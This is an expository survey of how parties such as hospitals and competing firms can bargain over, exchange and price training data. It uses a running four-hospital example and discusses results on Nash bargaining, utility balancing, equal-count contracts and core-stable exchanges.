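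Ariel Rubinstein's alternating-offers model (1982) describes how the parties reach an agreement, which Nash's solution does not. One party proposes a division, and the other accepts it or makes a counter-offer in the next round. Each round of delay multiplies the value of an agreement by a discount factor δ below 1. If both parties are equally patient, the proposer gets 1/(1 + δ) of the total in equilibrium, and the other party accepts at once. With δ = 0.9, the proposer gets 53%. As δ approaches 1, the division approaches the equal split of the Nash solution. If one party is less patient than the other, it gets less. *Multi-Party Data Pricing for Complex Data Trading Markets* (Mi, Han and Chen, 2025) applies this model to markets with several sellers and buyers, and bases each buyer's valuation on the usefulness, accuracy and timeliness of the data.

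### Barter among the four hospitals

*On the Theoretical Foundations of Data Exchange Economies* (2024) notes that some hospitals and universities face restrictions on buying or selling data for profit but would still like to exchange it. Suppose the four hospitals can only swap records in pairs, without payment, may not pass on what they receive, and incur the cost of 0.1 for each copy they give away.

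A, B and C have no reason to trade with one another, since each would spend 0.1 to receive records it already has. D can make a useful swap with any one of them. If it picks A, both end up with a model worth 1.0. D then has no reason to trade with B or C, because their records would add nothing to its model and each swap would cost it 0.1. The final models of A, B, C and D are therefore worth 1.0, 0.6, 0.6 and 1.0.

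| Arrangement | A | B and C (each) | D | Total | Total after costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No exchange | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| Model rewards, ρ = 0.5 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 1.0 | 3.12 | 2.72 |
| Pairwise barter | 1.0 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 3.2 | 3.0 |
| Pairwise trade with payments | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 4.0 | 3.6 |

The table assumes that contributing records to a pool also costs 0.1. At ρ = 0.7, model rewards would improve the models of A, B and C by less than 0.02, so they would refuse to take part. They would join only if ρ were about 0.51 or lower. At ρ = 0.5, A would end up 0.29 worse off after costs than under barter, while B and C, which get no improvement from barter, would be less than 0.01 better off.

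Barter violates symmetry, since B and C miss out only because D happened to choose A. It also leaves an incentive to use false names. If D picks its partner at random, A can raise its chance of being chosen from 1/3 to 1/2 by registering under two names.

Without payments, allowing resale would not help B and C, because they have nothing that A needs either. If payments were possible, B could buy D's records. They are worth 0.4 to B and cost D 0.1 to share, so the Nash solution sets a price of 0.25, and C could buy them on the same terms. The ban on resale would then matter, because without it A could offer B the same records for less, and competition between A and D could push the price down to 0.1.

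### When one party's better model costs another party profit

In the cases discussed so far, the cost of giving data away has been the same whoever receives it. When a firm gives data to a competitor, the cost depends on how the competitor uses it. *Data as Commodity* (2025) derives the value of data from the conflict between the seller's expected loss of exclusivity and the buyer's potential gain in accuracy.

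Tsoy and Konstantinov (2023), in *Strategic Data Sharing between Competitors*, give the example of taxi firms that train models to schedule their drivers. A firm with n records has a cost per kilometre of a + b/n^β, where a higher β means an easier learning task. The parameter γ measures how similar customers consider the firms' services, from 0 (unrelated) to almost 1 (interchangeable). Each firm decides how many kilometres to supply, and prices adjust.

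If two firms must share everything or nothing, the one with less data always profits from sharing. The other firm's costs also fall, but its rival's costs fall further. Firm i, with nᵢ records, profits from sharing with firm j if

$$(2-\gamma)\left[n_i^{-\beta} - (n_i+n_j)^{-\beta}\right] > \gamma\left[n_j^{-\beta} - n_i^{-\beta}\right]$$

The left side reflects firm i's own cost saving, and the right side reflects the cost advantage it gives up. With β = 1, the larger firm agrees only if the smaller one has more than √(γ/2) times as much data as it does. This threshold is 63% at γ = 0.8 and 45% at γ = 0.4. Price competition is usually fiercer than quantity competition, and it raises the threshold at γ = 0.8 to 77%. Under quantity competition at the same γ, a harder task, with β = 1/2, lowers the threshold from 63% to 58%.

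Firms unwilling to share all their data may still agree to share some. Tsoy and Konstantinov use the Nash bargaining solution to predict how much, assuming that data affect only a small part of total costs. The smaller firm always shares all its data. The amount the larger firm shares depends heavily on the two firms' relative size, for example when γ = 0.8 and β = 1 in Tsoy and Konstantinov's formula.

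| Smaller firm's data, compared with the larger firm's | Share of its data that the larger firm gives |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.13% |
| 50% | 16% |
| 80% | 85% |

A few extra records make a big difference to a firm with little data, so these agreements are less one-sided than they look if one only counts records. In all three cases, the smaller firm's cost per kilometre falls by 1.45 times as much as the larger firm's.

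Tsoy and Konstantinov also simulated markets with three or four firms, drawing the size of each firm's dataset at random and averaging over 10,000 runs. The firms took turns proposing coalitions, starting with the largest firm, and any invited firm could refuse. Coalitions were smaller when the firms' services were more similar. With three firms of fairly similar size and γ = 0.8, the average coalition had almost exactly 1.5 members, which is the average when two firms share data and leave the third out. Easier tasks also led to smaller coalitions, but by less than 0.1 members.

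In this model, two firms with equally good predictions can both make a profit because their services differ in other ways. Werner and colleagues study two firms whose products differ only in the quality of their models. Customers can buy the better model at a higher price, the worse one at a lower price, or neither. If the qualities are q_h and q_l, and both firms set the prices that suit them best, their revenues are

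$$U_h = \frac{4q_h^2(q_h-q_l)}{(4q_h-q_l)^2}, \qquad U_l = \frac{q_l q_h(q_h-q_l)}{(4q_h-q_l)^2}$$

Both are zero when the qualities are equal, because the firms then undercut each other until the price reaches zero. The table applies these formulas to firms that start with qualities of 0.4 and 0.8 and could both reach 1.0 by pooling all their data.

| Arrangement | Weaker firm's quality | Stronger firm's quality | Weaker firm's revenue | Stronger firm's revenue |
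|---|---|---|---|---|
| No sharing | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.016 | 0.131 |
| Only the weaker firm shares | 0.40 | 1.00 | 0.019 | 0.185 |
| Nash bargaining solution | 0.46 | 1.00 | 0.020 | 0.172 |
| Both share everything | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |

The weaker firm earns more even when it gives away its data for nothing in return, because a bigger difference in quality weakens price competition. Under the Nash solution, the weaker firm improves only slightly. Customers would be best off if both firms shared all their data, but neither firm would agree to that.

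Werner and colleagues designed a training procedure that reaches the Nash solution in small steps, so neither firm ever has a reason to quit. At each step, the stronger firm improves its model using feedback computed on the weaker firm's data. The weaker firm then improves its own model, but stops before further improvement would reduce the stronger firm's revenue. The procedure depends on both firms reporting honestly.

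A test of the new procedure used two firms with 1,000 handwritten digits each, mostly low digits for one and mostly high for the other. When both firms shared all their data, their revenues fell to zero. Under the new procedure, both earned more than when only the weaker firm shared. The formulas predict the weaker firm's gain but not the stronger firm's, since they imply that the stronger firm loses revenue whenever its rival improves. The stronger firm's gain must therefore have had another cause, such as a better model in that run.

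Full sharing is less harmful where firms do not compete on price, as with free search engines. In *Pareto-Optimal and Strategyproof Data-Sharing Between Competitors*, Colin-Mourre, Garrido-Lucero and Loiseau (2026) define a firm's profit as its market share multiplied by its model's precision, the probability that a visiting customer accepts its offer. Better models attract more visitors. In this setting, sharing everything maximises the firms' combined profit, but a firm with a lot of data may lose customers to its rivals.

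One proposed fixed contract keeps the ratio between the firms' precisions constant, so that neither takes customers from the other. If two firms have precisions of 0.8 and 0.6, and the pooled data would give 0.9, the larger firm gets all the data and reaches 0.9. The smaller firm gets just enough to reach 0.675, so both improve by 12.5%. The contract works however strongly customers respond to precision, so the firms do not have to agree on that. It assumes that all their records come from the same population.

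Competitors may also leave a data-sharing agreement as a group and share data only among themselves. Tang, Ray Chaudhury and colleagues (2026), in *The Stability of Data Exchange in Competitive Markets*, prove that if every customer chooses the firm with the best predictions, there is always a stable exchange, meaning one that no group wants to leave. There may be no stable exchange if customers respond more gradually to quality. A firm then profits from even a small improvement, so it may join a breakaway group that takes a lot of its data and gives it little in return. A stable exchange is again guaranteed if the members of each group divide their revenue equally.

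### Experiments with offers and trades

*Train 'n Trade* (Huang, Vishwakarma and Sala, 2023) describes a market in which firms trade trained parameters, the numbers a model learns, instead of data. A broker merges the seller's parameters with the buyer's in the proportion that works best on the broker's validation data, and privately tells the buyer how much its model would improve. If the buyer wants to go ahead, the broker uses the Nash bargaining solution to set the price halfway between the buyer's valuation and the seller's.

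In the main experiments, two participants trained image classifiers, each with a tenth of the usual data for half of the classes. They began trading after the fifth of 60 passes through their data. The table gives their accuracy when they trained alone, when they averaged their models without a broker (federated averaging), and when they used the market.

| Images | Alone | Federated averaging | Market |
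|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 68.5% and 73.0% | 82.0% and 82.0% | 87.0% and 87.0% |
| Small photographs, 10 classes | 71.1% and 70.6% | 70.4% and 67.9% | 79.9% and 79.9% |
| Small photographs, TinyImageNet | 21.7% and 15.9% | 20.0% and 19.3% | 31.7% and 31.8% |

The participants paid nothing in these experiments, so the gains came from how the broker merged models, not from bargaining. Trading only part of a model sometimes reduced accuracy. On the digits, exchanging the last two of five layers lowered one participant's accuracy from 71.3% to 66.3%, while exchanging the first two raised it to 78.9%. A trial before purchase is therefore useful even when the seller's model is good.

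Huang and colleagues tested prices only on artificial data. The seller had to estimate the buyer's valuation from what the broker disclosed. Prices rose for whichever participant had the better model at the time, but they differed from what they would have been if the seller had known the buyer's valuation.

Parties can also trade without revealing their valuations to anyone. Murthy, Karabag and Topcu (2024), in *Sequential Resource Trading Using Comparison-Based Gradient Estimation*, designed an algorithm that relies only on whether the partner accepts or rejects each offer. It starts with a wide range of preferences the partner might have. After a rejection, it rules out the preferences under which the partner would have accepted, and it chooses offers so that each rejection eliminates about half of those remaining. Repeated rejections can eventually show that no trade would benefit both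 sides by more than a small amount.

In 500 simulated scenarios, the new algorithm tested by Murthy and colleagues generally reached a given level of joint benefit with fewer offers than random search or a greedy method that favours the offers best for its own side. They also ran 145 sessions in which people traded three kinds of fruit with a computer. People accepted an average of 10.0 trades from the new algorithm, 5.7 from random offers and 4.1 from the greedy method. Each accepted trade took 38 seconds with the new algorithm, 62 with random offers and 70 with the greedy method.

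More trades did not always leave people better off. When both sides wanted similar fruit, 67% of the trades that people accepted from the new algorithm reduced their score, as did over 90% of those they accepted under the other two methods. When the two sides wanted different fruit, random offers produced the highest joint benefit. Differences in joint benefit between the methods were mostly small compared with the variation between sessions.

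It is unclear how well this would work for data. Fruit, unlike data, cannot be copied, so two people who want the same fruit are in conflict. The algorithm also relies on small trades having small, predictable effects. The effects of trading data can be less predictable, since the first records of a new disease may matter much more than the next thousand.

In the Machine Learning Data Marketplace, software agents with limited budgets buy and sell batches of data. In the version that Baghcheband, Soares and Reis (2025) describe in *UxV-DPN*, the seller values a batch with a variant of the Shapley value and sets an asking price. The buyer calculates its own price and accepts the offer if the asking price is no higher. If the asking price exceeds the buyer's price by more than 25%, the buyer ends the negotiation. Otherwise it makes a counter-offer, which the seller accepts if it is within 25%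 of the asking price.

They tested this with five agents that used nearest-neighbour classifiers on 48 public datasets. Each agent had a budget of 1,000 and ten rounds to trade. Negotiation raised accuracy by about 5% compared with no trading. In a simpler market, where buyers paid the asking price whenever they could afford it, the gain was about 6%, but buyers spent nearly twice as much.

Negotiation saved money in this test but did not help buyers tell useful data from useless data. The seller and the buyer each set a price by multiplying the same valuation by a factor that reflects their own circumstances, such as their remaining budget. If the seller's factor is 0.4 and the buyer's is 0.5, the buyer accepts the offer at any valuation. Within its budget, a buyer is therefore as willing to accept records that duplicate its own as records that fill a gap.

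*CNP-MLDM* (Baghcheband, Soares and Reis, 2024) presents an earlier version, in which buyers can compare several offers by their ratio of value to price. Agents that traded this way predicted better than agents that did not trade, and nearly as well as a single agent with all the data. The experiment did not test the negotiation method that this version replaced, so it does not show whether this version works better.

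### Few direct comparisons with Shapley allocation

No published experiment appears to compare what parties get from negotiation with what the same parties, starting with the same data, get from a Shapley-based allocation.

Baghcheband, Soares and Reis (2024), in *Shapley-Based Data Valuation Method for the Machine Learning Data Markets (MLDM)*, compare two ways for agents to value data in the same market. With five agents and 45 datasets, Shapley-based valuation led to slightly better predictions than valuing data by performance. The agents traded under both methods, so the result doesn't show whether they should negotiate at all.

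*Negotiating Team Formation Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) compares negotiated shares with Shapley values, but in a game that does not involve data. Trained agents negotiated which teams to form and how to divide the reward. Their shares correlated strongly with their Shapley values, although in some rare versions of the game the division was more equal than the Shapley values predicted. This may not carry over to data exchange, because in this game one agent's share of the reward reduced what was left for the others.

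A direct comparison would have to measure each party's performance on its own task under both rules and account for costs and payments. The four-hospital example does this on a small scale, but its results depend on the assumed cost of 0.1 and on three hospitals having identical records.

### Judging data before seeing them

Hospital A could bargain sensibly with D because it knew how much D's records would improve its model. Real parties have to estimate this before they see the data. A buyer that has a full copy no longer needs to pay for it, so sellers are reluctant to let buyers inspect all the data first. The economist Kenneth Arrow described this problem for information in general in 1962.

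Uncertainty can prevent useful trades. Suppose A knows that two of the other three hospitals hold the same records as it does, but not which two. Swapping with one of the three at random has an expected gain of 0.4/3, or about 0.13, which exceeds the cost of 0.1. Adding another hospital with A's records would reduce the expected gain to 0.1, and A would have no reason to trade, even though D's records would still be worth 0.4 to it. D could not solve this problem by showing A a sample, because in this example a few of D's records are enough to train the model.

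Tsoy and Konstantinov avoid the difficulty by assuming that firms know the size and statistical characteristics of their competitors' datasets. Hospitals could publish such descriptions, but these may not reveal errors in the records or how much the records overlap with another hospital's.

Another approach is to let the price depend on how much the data improve the model, so the buyer bears less of the risk that the data turn out to be useless. Cui (2024), in *A Bargaining-based Approach for Feature Trading in Vertical Federated Learning*, studies this approach for a buyer that wants more information about people already in its dataset, such as a bank's customers. Cui proves that bargaining has an equilibrium both when the parties know the improvement in advance and when they do not, and proposes strategies for estimating it while they bargain. By contrast, the buyer in *Selling Training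 Data* (2026) pays before seeing any predictions based on the purchased data. The seller offers a menu of datasets and prices, and the buyer chooses using what it knows about how well its own data usually predict.

A trial can give a more precise answer. The broker in *Train 'n Trade* runs one, but both sides have to trust the broker, and it measures the improvement on its own validation data, so the result might mislead a buyer with unusual patients. *SecDVA* (2026) uses cryptography to let the buyer and seller run the test together while keeping the seller's dataset and the buyer's test cases private. The buyer learns how much the data would improve its own model on its own cases, which is the figure it needs for bargaining. It would have to repeat the test for every dataset or bundle it is considering.

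Shapley-based schemes that use a trusted central party do not require the parties to make such estimates, because the central party can train models on everyone's data. But the parties must hand over their data before they know what they will receive in return.

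## Exchange rules based on reciprocity and stability

Sharing data is less risky when the parties agree in advance on a rule that ties what each receives to what it gives. A central body can apply the rule to all parties at once, or the parties can write it into a standing contract, so they don't have to negotiate every exchange.

### Utility balancing

Bhaskara and colleagues designed an exchange rule under which each party must improve the others' models by as much, in total, as the others improve its own. A trusted clearinghouse has access to all the data and knows every party's prediction task. It decides whose data to use to improve each party's model, and sends back the improved models instead of the data itself.

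When party j receives the data of a group S, the clearinghouse divides j's gain among the members of S using recipient-specific Shapley values. Let φᵢⱼ(S) be party i's share of that gain, and let xⱼ(S) be the probability that j receives the data of exactly the group S. The balance condition for party i is

$$\sum_{S} x_i(S)\, g_i(S) \;=\; \sum_{j \neq i}\; \sum_{S \ni i} x_j(S)\, \phi_{ij}(S)$$

The left side is the improvement i expects to receive, and the right side is the improvement it expects to give.

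Without the probabilities, the clearinghouse would have to either give a party a whole dataset or withhold it, and the four hospitals could not exchange anything useful. A would earn a credit of 0.6, 0.3 or 0.2 for giving D its data, depending on whether B and C gave theirs too. But A can gain only 0.4 or nothing from D's data, so A's account would never balance.

If the clearinghouse can randomize, it can always give D the data of A, B and C, and give each of them D's data with probability ½. A, B and C then each give 0.2 and receive 0.4 × ½ = 0.2, while D gives and receives 0.6. The expected values of the models are 0.8, 0.8, 0.8 and 1.0. No balanced exchange has a higher total, because A, B and C can gain only from D, and D can receive at most 0.6 and may not give more than that.

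Other balanced exchanges reach the same total. If the clearinghouse gave D only the data of A and B, then A and B would each earn a credit of 0.3 and receive D's data three quarters of the time. C would give nothing and receive nothing, which also counts as balanced. So the condition doesn't guarantee equal treatment for hospitals with identical records.

| Exchange | A | B | C | D | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
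| None | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 2.2 |
| Balanced, everyone takes part | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 3.4 |
| Balanced, C left out | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 3.4 |
| Balanced, at most one partner each | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 3.0 |
| Everyone shares everything | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 4.0 |

The scheme of Nguyen and colleagues also gave the values 0.8 and 1.0 when no hospital had any money. Under that scheme A always got a model worth 0.8, whereas here it gets the full model half the time and otherwise keeps its own, worth 0.6. Bhaskara and colleagues assume that the parties exchange many times, with new datasets and models, so that chance differences average out. A hospital that took part only once could easily give its data and get nothing back.

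If everyone shared everything, D would give 1.2 and receive only 0.6, while A, B and C would each receive 0.2 more than they gave. Bhaskara and colleagues extend their method to allow such imbalances. Parties that receive more than they give pay, and those that give more than they receive are paid. At a price of 1 per unit of improvement, A, B and C would each pay 0.2 and D would be paid 0.6, the same amounts as in the scheme of Nguyen and colleagues.

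### Finding a balanced exchange

Finding the balanced exchange with the highest total improvement is NP-hard when data have diminishing returns and Shapley shares determine the credit, so computer scientists expect no method to be both fast and exact for large groups. The problem is a linear programme with one variable for each pairing of a party with a group that might give it data. With ten parties, it has 5,110 variables, which a standard solver can handle, but with twenty it has over ten million.

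For larger groups, Bhaskara and colleagues approximate the solution in rounds. Each round puts more weight on the balance conditions that earlier rounds violated, then picks a set of givers with similar weights for each recipient. The average over the rounds gives the probabilities. For n parties, the total improvement is at least a fraction of order 1/log n of the best possible, and no party's account is out of balance by more than a chosen ε. The constants as stated in the proof guarantee only about 2% of the best total for twenty parties, so the guarantee is little help in predicting how well the method works in practice.

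Bhaskara and colleagues ran a simulation on neighbourhoods from a street map of Manhattan, giving each of 20 parties a route. Each party started with two to nine measurements of the delay on every street along its route, and wanted more to estimate the delays precisely. On average, the approximate method produced 1.8 times as much total improvement as the best set of trades between pairs.

The comparison somewhat favours the new method, because the pairwise benchmark limited each party to one trading partner, whereas in reality a party could make several swaps. The experiment used real streets but artificial delays, and Bhaskara and colleagues present it as a proof of concept. In the four-hospital example, balanced exchange gives a total improvement of 1.2, which is 1.5 times the 0.8 achieved when each hospital has one partner.

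Parties might also hide some of their data or tasks from the clearinghouse. Bhaskara and colleagues describe a simple rule that gives them no reason to. It finds the ring of parties, each giving data to the next, in which the smallest gain is as large as possible. Those parties trade and drop out, and the rule repeats the search among the rest. In the four-hospital example, the rule would pair A with D and leave B and C with nothing. Such losses are hard to avoid, at least when credit is proportional to the amount of data. In that case, any rule that removes the incentive to hide data or tasks and doesn't hold back trades unnecessarily can fall short of the best total by a factor that grows like √n.

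### Counting records

Balancing improvements requires somebody to measure them. Hakim, Papadimitriou and Yannakakis (2026), in *Fair Data-Exchange Mechanisms*, propose a contract that only requires counting. Every two parties swap equal numbers of records, as many as the one with fewer records has. If party i has collected xᵢ records, it ends up with

$$t_i = x_i + \sum_{j \neq i} \min(x_i, x_j)$$

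If the four hospitals have equally large datasets, each receives everybody's records and reaches 1.0. The total of 4.0 is the highest of any exchange, and achieving it requires no money, lottery or Shapley values.

The contract does so well here because it ignores how useful the records are. D improves three hospitals' results by 0.4 each and gains 0.6 in return, and the contract does not require those gains to be balanced. A fifth hospital with the same number of records, all useless, would also receive everything. The contract also makes A, B and C swap identical records with each other. If the giver loses 0.1 for each copy, as in the bargaining example, every hospital loses 0.3 and the net total is 2.8, less than the 3.0 from a single swap between A and D.

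Hakim and colleagues focused mainly on how much data the parties collect, which the other exchange rules take as given. If everybody shares everything, a party can leave the collecting to others. Under the equal-count contract, a party that collects one record fewer also receives one record fewer from every party that has at least as many.

Suppose four clinics draw on the same population, collecting a record costs 1, and having t records is worth 20√t to each clinic. The clinics are in equilibrium when none of them would gain by changing only how many records it collects.

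| Arrangement | Each clinic collects | Each clinic can use | Net benefit per clinic |
|---|---|---|---|
| No sharing | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Unrestricted sharing, equal effort | 25 | 100 | 175 |
| Equal-count contract, lowest equilibrium | 25 | 100 | 175 |
| Equal-count contract, highest equilibrium | 400 | 1,600 | 400 |

When each clinic has collected 400 records, another record is worth 0.25 to it. Collecting one fewer would save 1 but lose four records, worth 1 in total, so no clinic gains by cutting back. Collecting one more would cost 1 and add only that record, because the other clinics have none left to match it.

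The same reasoning supports much lower levels of collection. If every clinic has 25 records, an extra one is worth 1 and costs 1, so no clinic has a reason to collect more on its own. Any common level between 25 and 400 is an equilibrium, and at 25 the clinics are no better off than with unrestricted sharing. The contract makes more collection possible, but the clinics still have to coordinate on a higher level.

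A central body can recommend the highest equilibrium. Hakim and colleagues prove that every party likes this equilibrium at least as much as any other, and that no other set of collection levels, equilibrium or not, would make one party better off without making another worse off. To find it, the central body calculates how high a collection level each party would choose if all the others matched it, fixes the level of the party that would stop first, and repeats the calculation for the rest. The number of steps grows only with the square of the number of parties.

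The central body bases its recommendation on the costs and benefits that the parties report. The parties have no reason to lie if a party that collects less than its recommended amount receives nothing, and one that collects more receives nothing for the extra records. Without such enforcement, a party can gain by lying. Hakim and colleagues give an example in which records cost 1 each, one party gains 100 from having ten, and another gains 20 from having eight. If both tell the truth, the central body recommends collecting six and four, and the first party nets 94. If the first party pretends to have no use for data, the second has to collect eight. The first can then quietly collect five, receive five in exchange and net 95.

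The proofs assume that records are genuine and interchangeable and that the parties' datasets do not overlap. The four-hospital example breaks the last two assumptions, since A, B and C hold identical records and D's are of a different kind. The assumption that records are genuine matters most in practice, because a party that receives more data for contributing more records has a reason to pad its dataset with copies or inventions. Hakim and colleagues leave this problem open.

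### Exchanges that no group wants to leave

Some parties may still leave a balanced exchange if they would do better by themselves. An exchange is core-stable if no group of parties could arrange an exchange among themselves that every member would strictly prefer.

Both balanced exchanges with a total of 3.4 are core-stable, because D already has a perfect model and A, B and C cannot improve without D. The exchange between A and D alone is not stable, because B, C and D could leave together and reach 0.9, 0.9 and 1.0 with a balanced exchange of their own.

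*On the Theoretical Foundations of Data Exchange Economies* studies whether an exchange can always be both stable and reciprocal. An exchange is reciprocal when each party's gain equals its total credit for other parties' gains. Either property is easy to get alone, since an exchange is reciprocal if nobody shares anything and stable if everybody shares everything. The paper proves that an exchange with both properties always exists if parties can share fractions of their datasets, gains change continuously and never fall as a party receives more data, and credit follows a few basic rules that Shapley shares satisfy.

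The proof can be pictured as a graph with an arrow from one party to another whenever the first withholds some of its data from the second. If the arrows never form a loop, the exchange is stable, because some party has no arrow pointing at it. That party receives all the others' data and has no reason to leave. The same argument applies to the remaining parties, one at a time. The proof then adjusts how much each party shares until what it contributes balances what it receives, while keeping enough sharing in every possible loop to preserve stability.

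Bhaskara and colleagues proved a similar result, but only for approximate stability and only against groups whose own exchange would also be balanced. *On the Theoretical Foundations* allows a breakaway group to share data on any terms. This makes stability harder to achieve but more convincing, since a group that leaves need not follow the old rules.

Requiring an exchange to be stable can reduce the total improvement across parties. Bhaskara and colleagues construct a case in which two parties have a lot of useful data for each other, while everyone else depends on a long chain of exchanges that runs through them. The two do best by trading with each other, which leaves almost nothing for the rest. With 102 parties, an exchange that maintains the chain has a total improvement of at least 102 units, but no stable exchange achieves more than 40. The example credits givers in proportion to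 how much data they supply, and it is unknown whether the loss can be as large with Shapley shares. A clearinghouse could compromise by choosing at random between a stable exchange and the one with the highest total.

Finding a stable and reciprocal exchange may also be slow. For data with diminishing returns, *On the Theoretical Foundations* gives an algorithm that repeatedly finds parties that give much more than they receive and either reduces what they give or increases what they receive. It eventually reaches an approximate solution, but the paper doesn't show that it does so quickly.

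### Stability when sharing is costly

The existence result assumes that sharing is free. *On the Existence and Complexity of Core-Stable Data Exchanges* (Song, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2025) subtracts a cost of sharing from each party's gain and drops the reciprocity requirement. It proves that a stable exchange exists if gains have diminishing returns and each additional piece of data costs at least as much to share as the one before.

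Without these conditions, there may be no stable arrangement, meaning one that nobody has a reason to change. In their example with three parties, a dataset is useful only if the recipient gets nearly all of it, and a party that shares with both others at once loses more than it can gain. If nobody shares, two of the parties gain by starting to. Whichever two trade, one of them would rather trade with the third. If each party gives to the next in a circle, one of them loses more than it gains and drops out.

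For the four hospitals, even a small cost of sharing makes the stable outcome much worse for A, B and C. Suppose sharing a whole dataset costs 0.1, and the gain and the cost are both proportional to the fraction shared. D needs the records of only one of the other three hospitals. If A asked for half of D's data in return for its own, B could offer the same records for a little less, and C for less still. This competition continues until D gives up only a quarter of its data, which improves the supplier's model by 0.1 and just covers the supplier's cost. After costs, A, B and C end up at 0.6, no better than alone, and D at 0.975.

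Utility balancing, by contrast, gave A, B and C an improvement of 0.2 each. The stability rule favors parties that have alternatives, and D is the only one that does here.

Song and colleagues show that deciding whether a stable exchange exists is NP-hard in general. Even when their two conditions guarantee one, finding it is PPAD-hard, so computer scientists don't expect any method to be fast in every case. However, in simulations where parties pooled measurements to estimate averages, the number of main steps in their algorithm grew only in proportion to the number of parties.

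### A contract for competing firms

The contract from Colin-Mourre and colleagues, which keeps the ratio between competing firms' precisions constant, also works for more than two firms. If P(n) is the precision of a model trained on n records, firm i ends up with

$$N_i = P^{-1}\!\left(P(n_{\text{total}})\,\frac{P(n_i)}{P(n_{\text{largest}})}\right)$$

records, where nᵢ is what it started with. In their model, the contract is Pareto efficient because the largest firm gets all the data. As long as no firm has everything, the firms can always find an improvement for everyone.

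Colin-Mourre and colleagues prove that if precision has diminishing returns, a firm never gains by understating how much data it has. The firm would keep its hidden records and its rivals would receive less, but it would also receive less itself.

They tested the contract on hotel bookings from the travel site Expedia. They trained models to predict which of 100 groups of hotels a customer would book from, and counted a prediction as successful if the right group was among the model's top one, three or five guesses. They divided 20,000 records among two to ten imaginary firms. The contract raised every firm's profit, by 8% to 68%. Gains were smallest for two firms of very different sizes with an easy task, and largest for many firms of similar size with a hard one.

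These profits are calculated from the model's formula, not observed from customers. With no outside competitors and constant market shares, a firm's profit rises by exactly as much as its precision, so the experiment measures how much more accurate the firms' models become with more data. Gains rose with the number of firms partly because the total number of records was fixed, so each firm started with fewer records when there were more firms.

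The precision curves did not quite have diminishing returns, so the proof about honest reporting did not strictly apply. Even so, a single firm could gain at most 0.04% by understating its data, and when two firms did so at once, neither gained more than 1.4%.

If the four hospitals were competing firms with equally large datasets, the contract would give each of them all the data. With market shares proportional to precision, A's profit would rise by 53% and D's by 244%. The gains would not be equal as promised, because D's records come from a different population.

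### The core as a way to divide a fixed total

Payments pᵢ are in the core if they add up to v(N) and every coalition S receives at least v(S), the amount it could earn by itself. Game theorists originally used the core to divide a fixed total, and Yan and Procaccia proposed it as an alternative to the Shapley value for valuing data.

For the four hospitals, this core is empty. A, B and C would each need at least 0.6 and D at least 0.4, a total of 2.2, but there is only 1.0 to divide. The data-exchange version of the core is not empty, because all four hospitals can have the full model at once.

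When the core is empty, one can use the least core, which allows every coalition to fall short by the same amount e and makes e as small as possible:

$$\min e \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_{i \in N} p_i = v(N), \qquad \sum_{i \in S} p_i \ge v(S) - e \;\text{ for every other coalition } S$$

*Data Banzhaf* (2022) describes e as the smallest subsidy that would keep every coalition from leaving. For the four hospitals, A and D together must receive at least 1.0 − e, which leaves at most e for B and C. B and C must each receive at least 0.6 − e, so 2(0.6 − e) can't exceed e, and the smallest possible e is 0.4. The only payments that achieve this are 0.2 each for A, B and C and 0.4 for D, which equal the Shapley values.

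The least core and the Shapley value can give different results. For the three hospitals with 1, 2 and 4 records from the same population, the largest hospital gets 0.58 under the least core and 0.55 under the Shapley value. The smallest gets between 0.12 and 0.14 under the least core and 0.18 under the Shapley value. The least core allows any amount in that range, with the middle hospital getting the rest, so the parties would need another rule to choose one.

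Calculating the least core exactly requires v for every coalition, as with Shapley values. Yan and Procaccia prove that one can approximate it efficiently to any desired accuracy. They also report that it identified important training data better than the Shapley value did in their experiments. Benmerzoug and de Benito Delgado (2023), in *[Re] If you like Shapley, then you'll love the core*, repeated the experiments and concluded that the least core estimated by sampling depends so much on the features of the learning problem that it is difficult to apply.

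Later comparisons are also mixed. *Approximating the Core via Iterative Coalition Sampling* reports tests in which researchers removed the highest-ranked data 5% at a time and retrained the model. On house prices and diabetes records, performance fell more with the least-core ranking than with the Shapley ranking, which suggests that the data it ranked highest were more important. On chatbot ratings, the Shapley ranking did better.

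Part of the difficulty may be choosing among the many payments the least core can allow. *Rethinking Least-Core Computation in Contextual-Distractor Games* (2026) compares several ways of computing the least core on Yan and Procaccia's task. One new variant ranked training data better than both the Shapley value and the usual least-core method in nearly all comparisons. However, all these experiments rank individual training examples, which cannot leave a collaboration, so it remains untested whether least-core payments would persuade organisations to stay.
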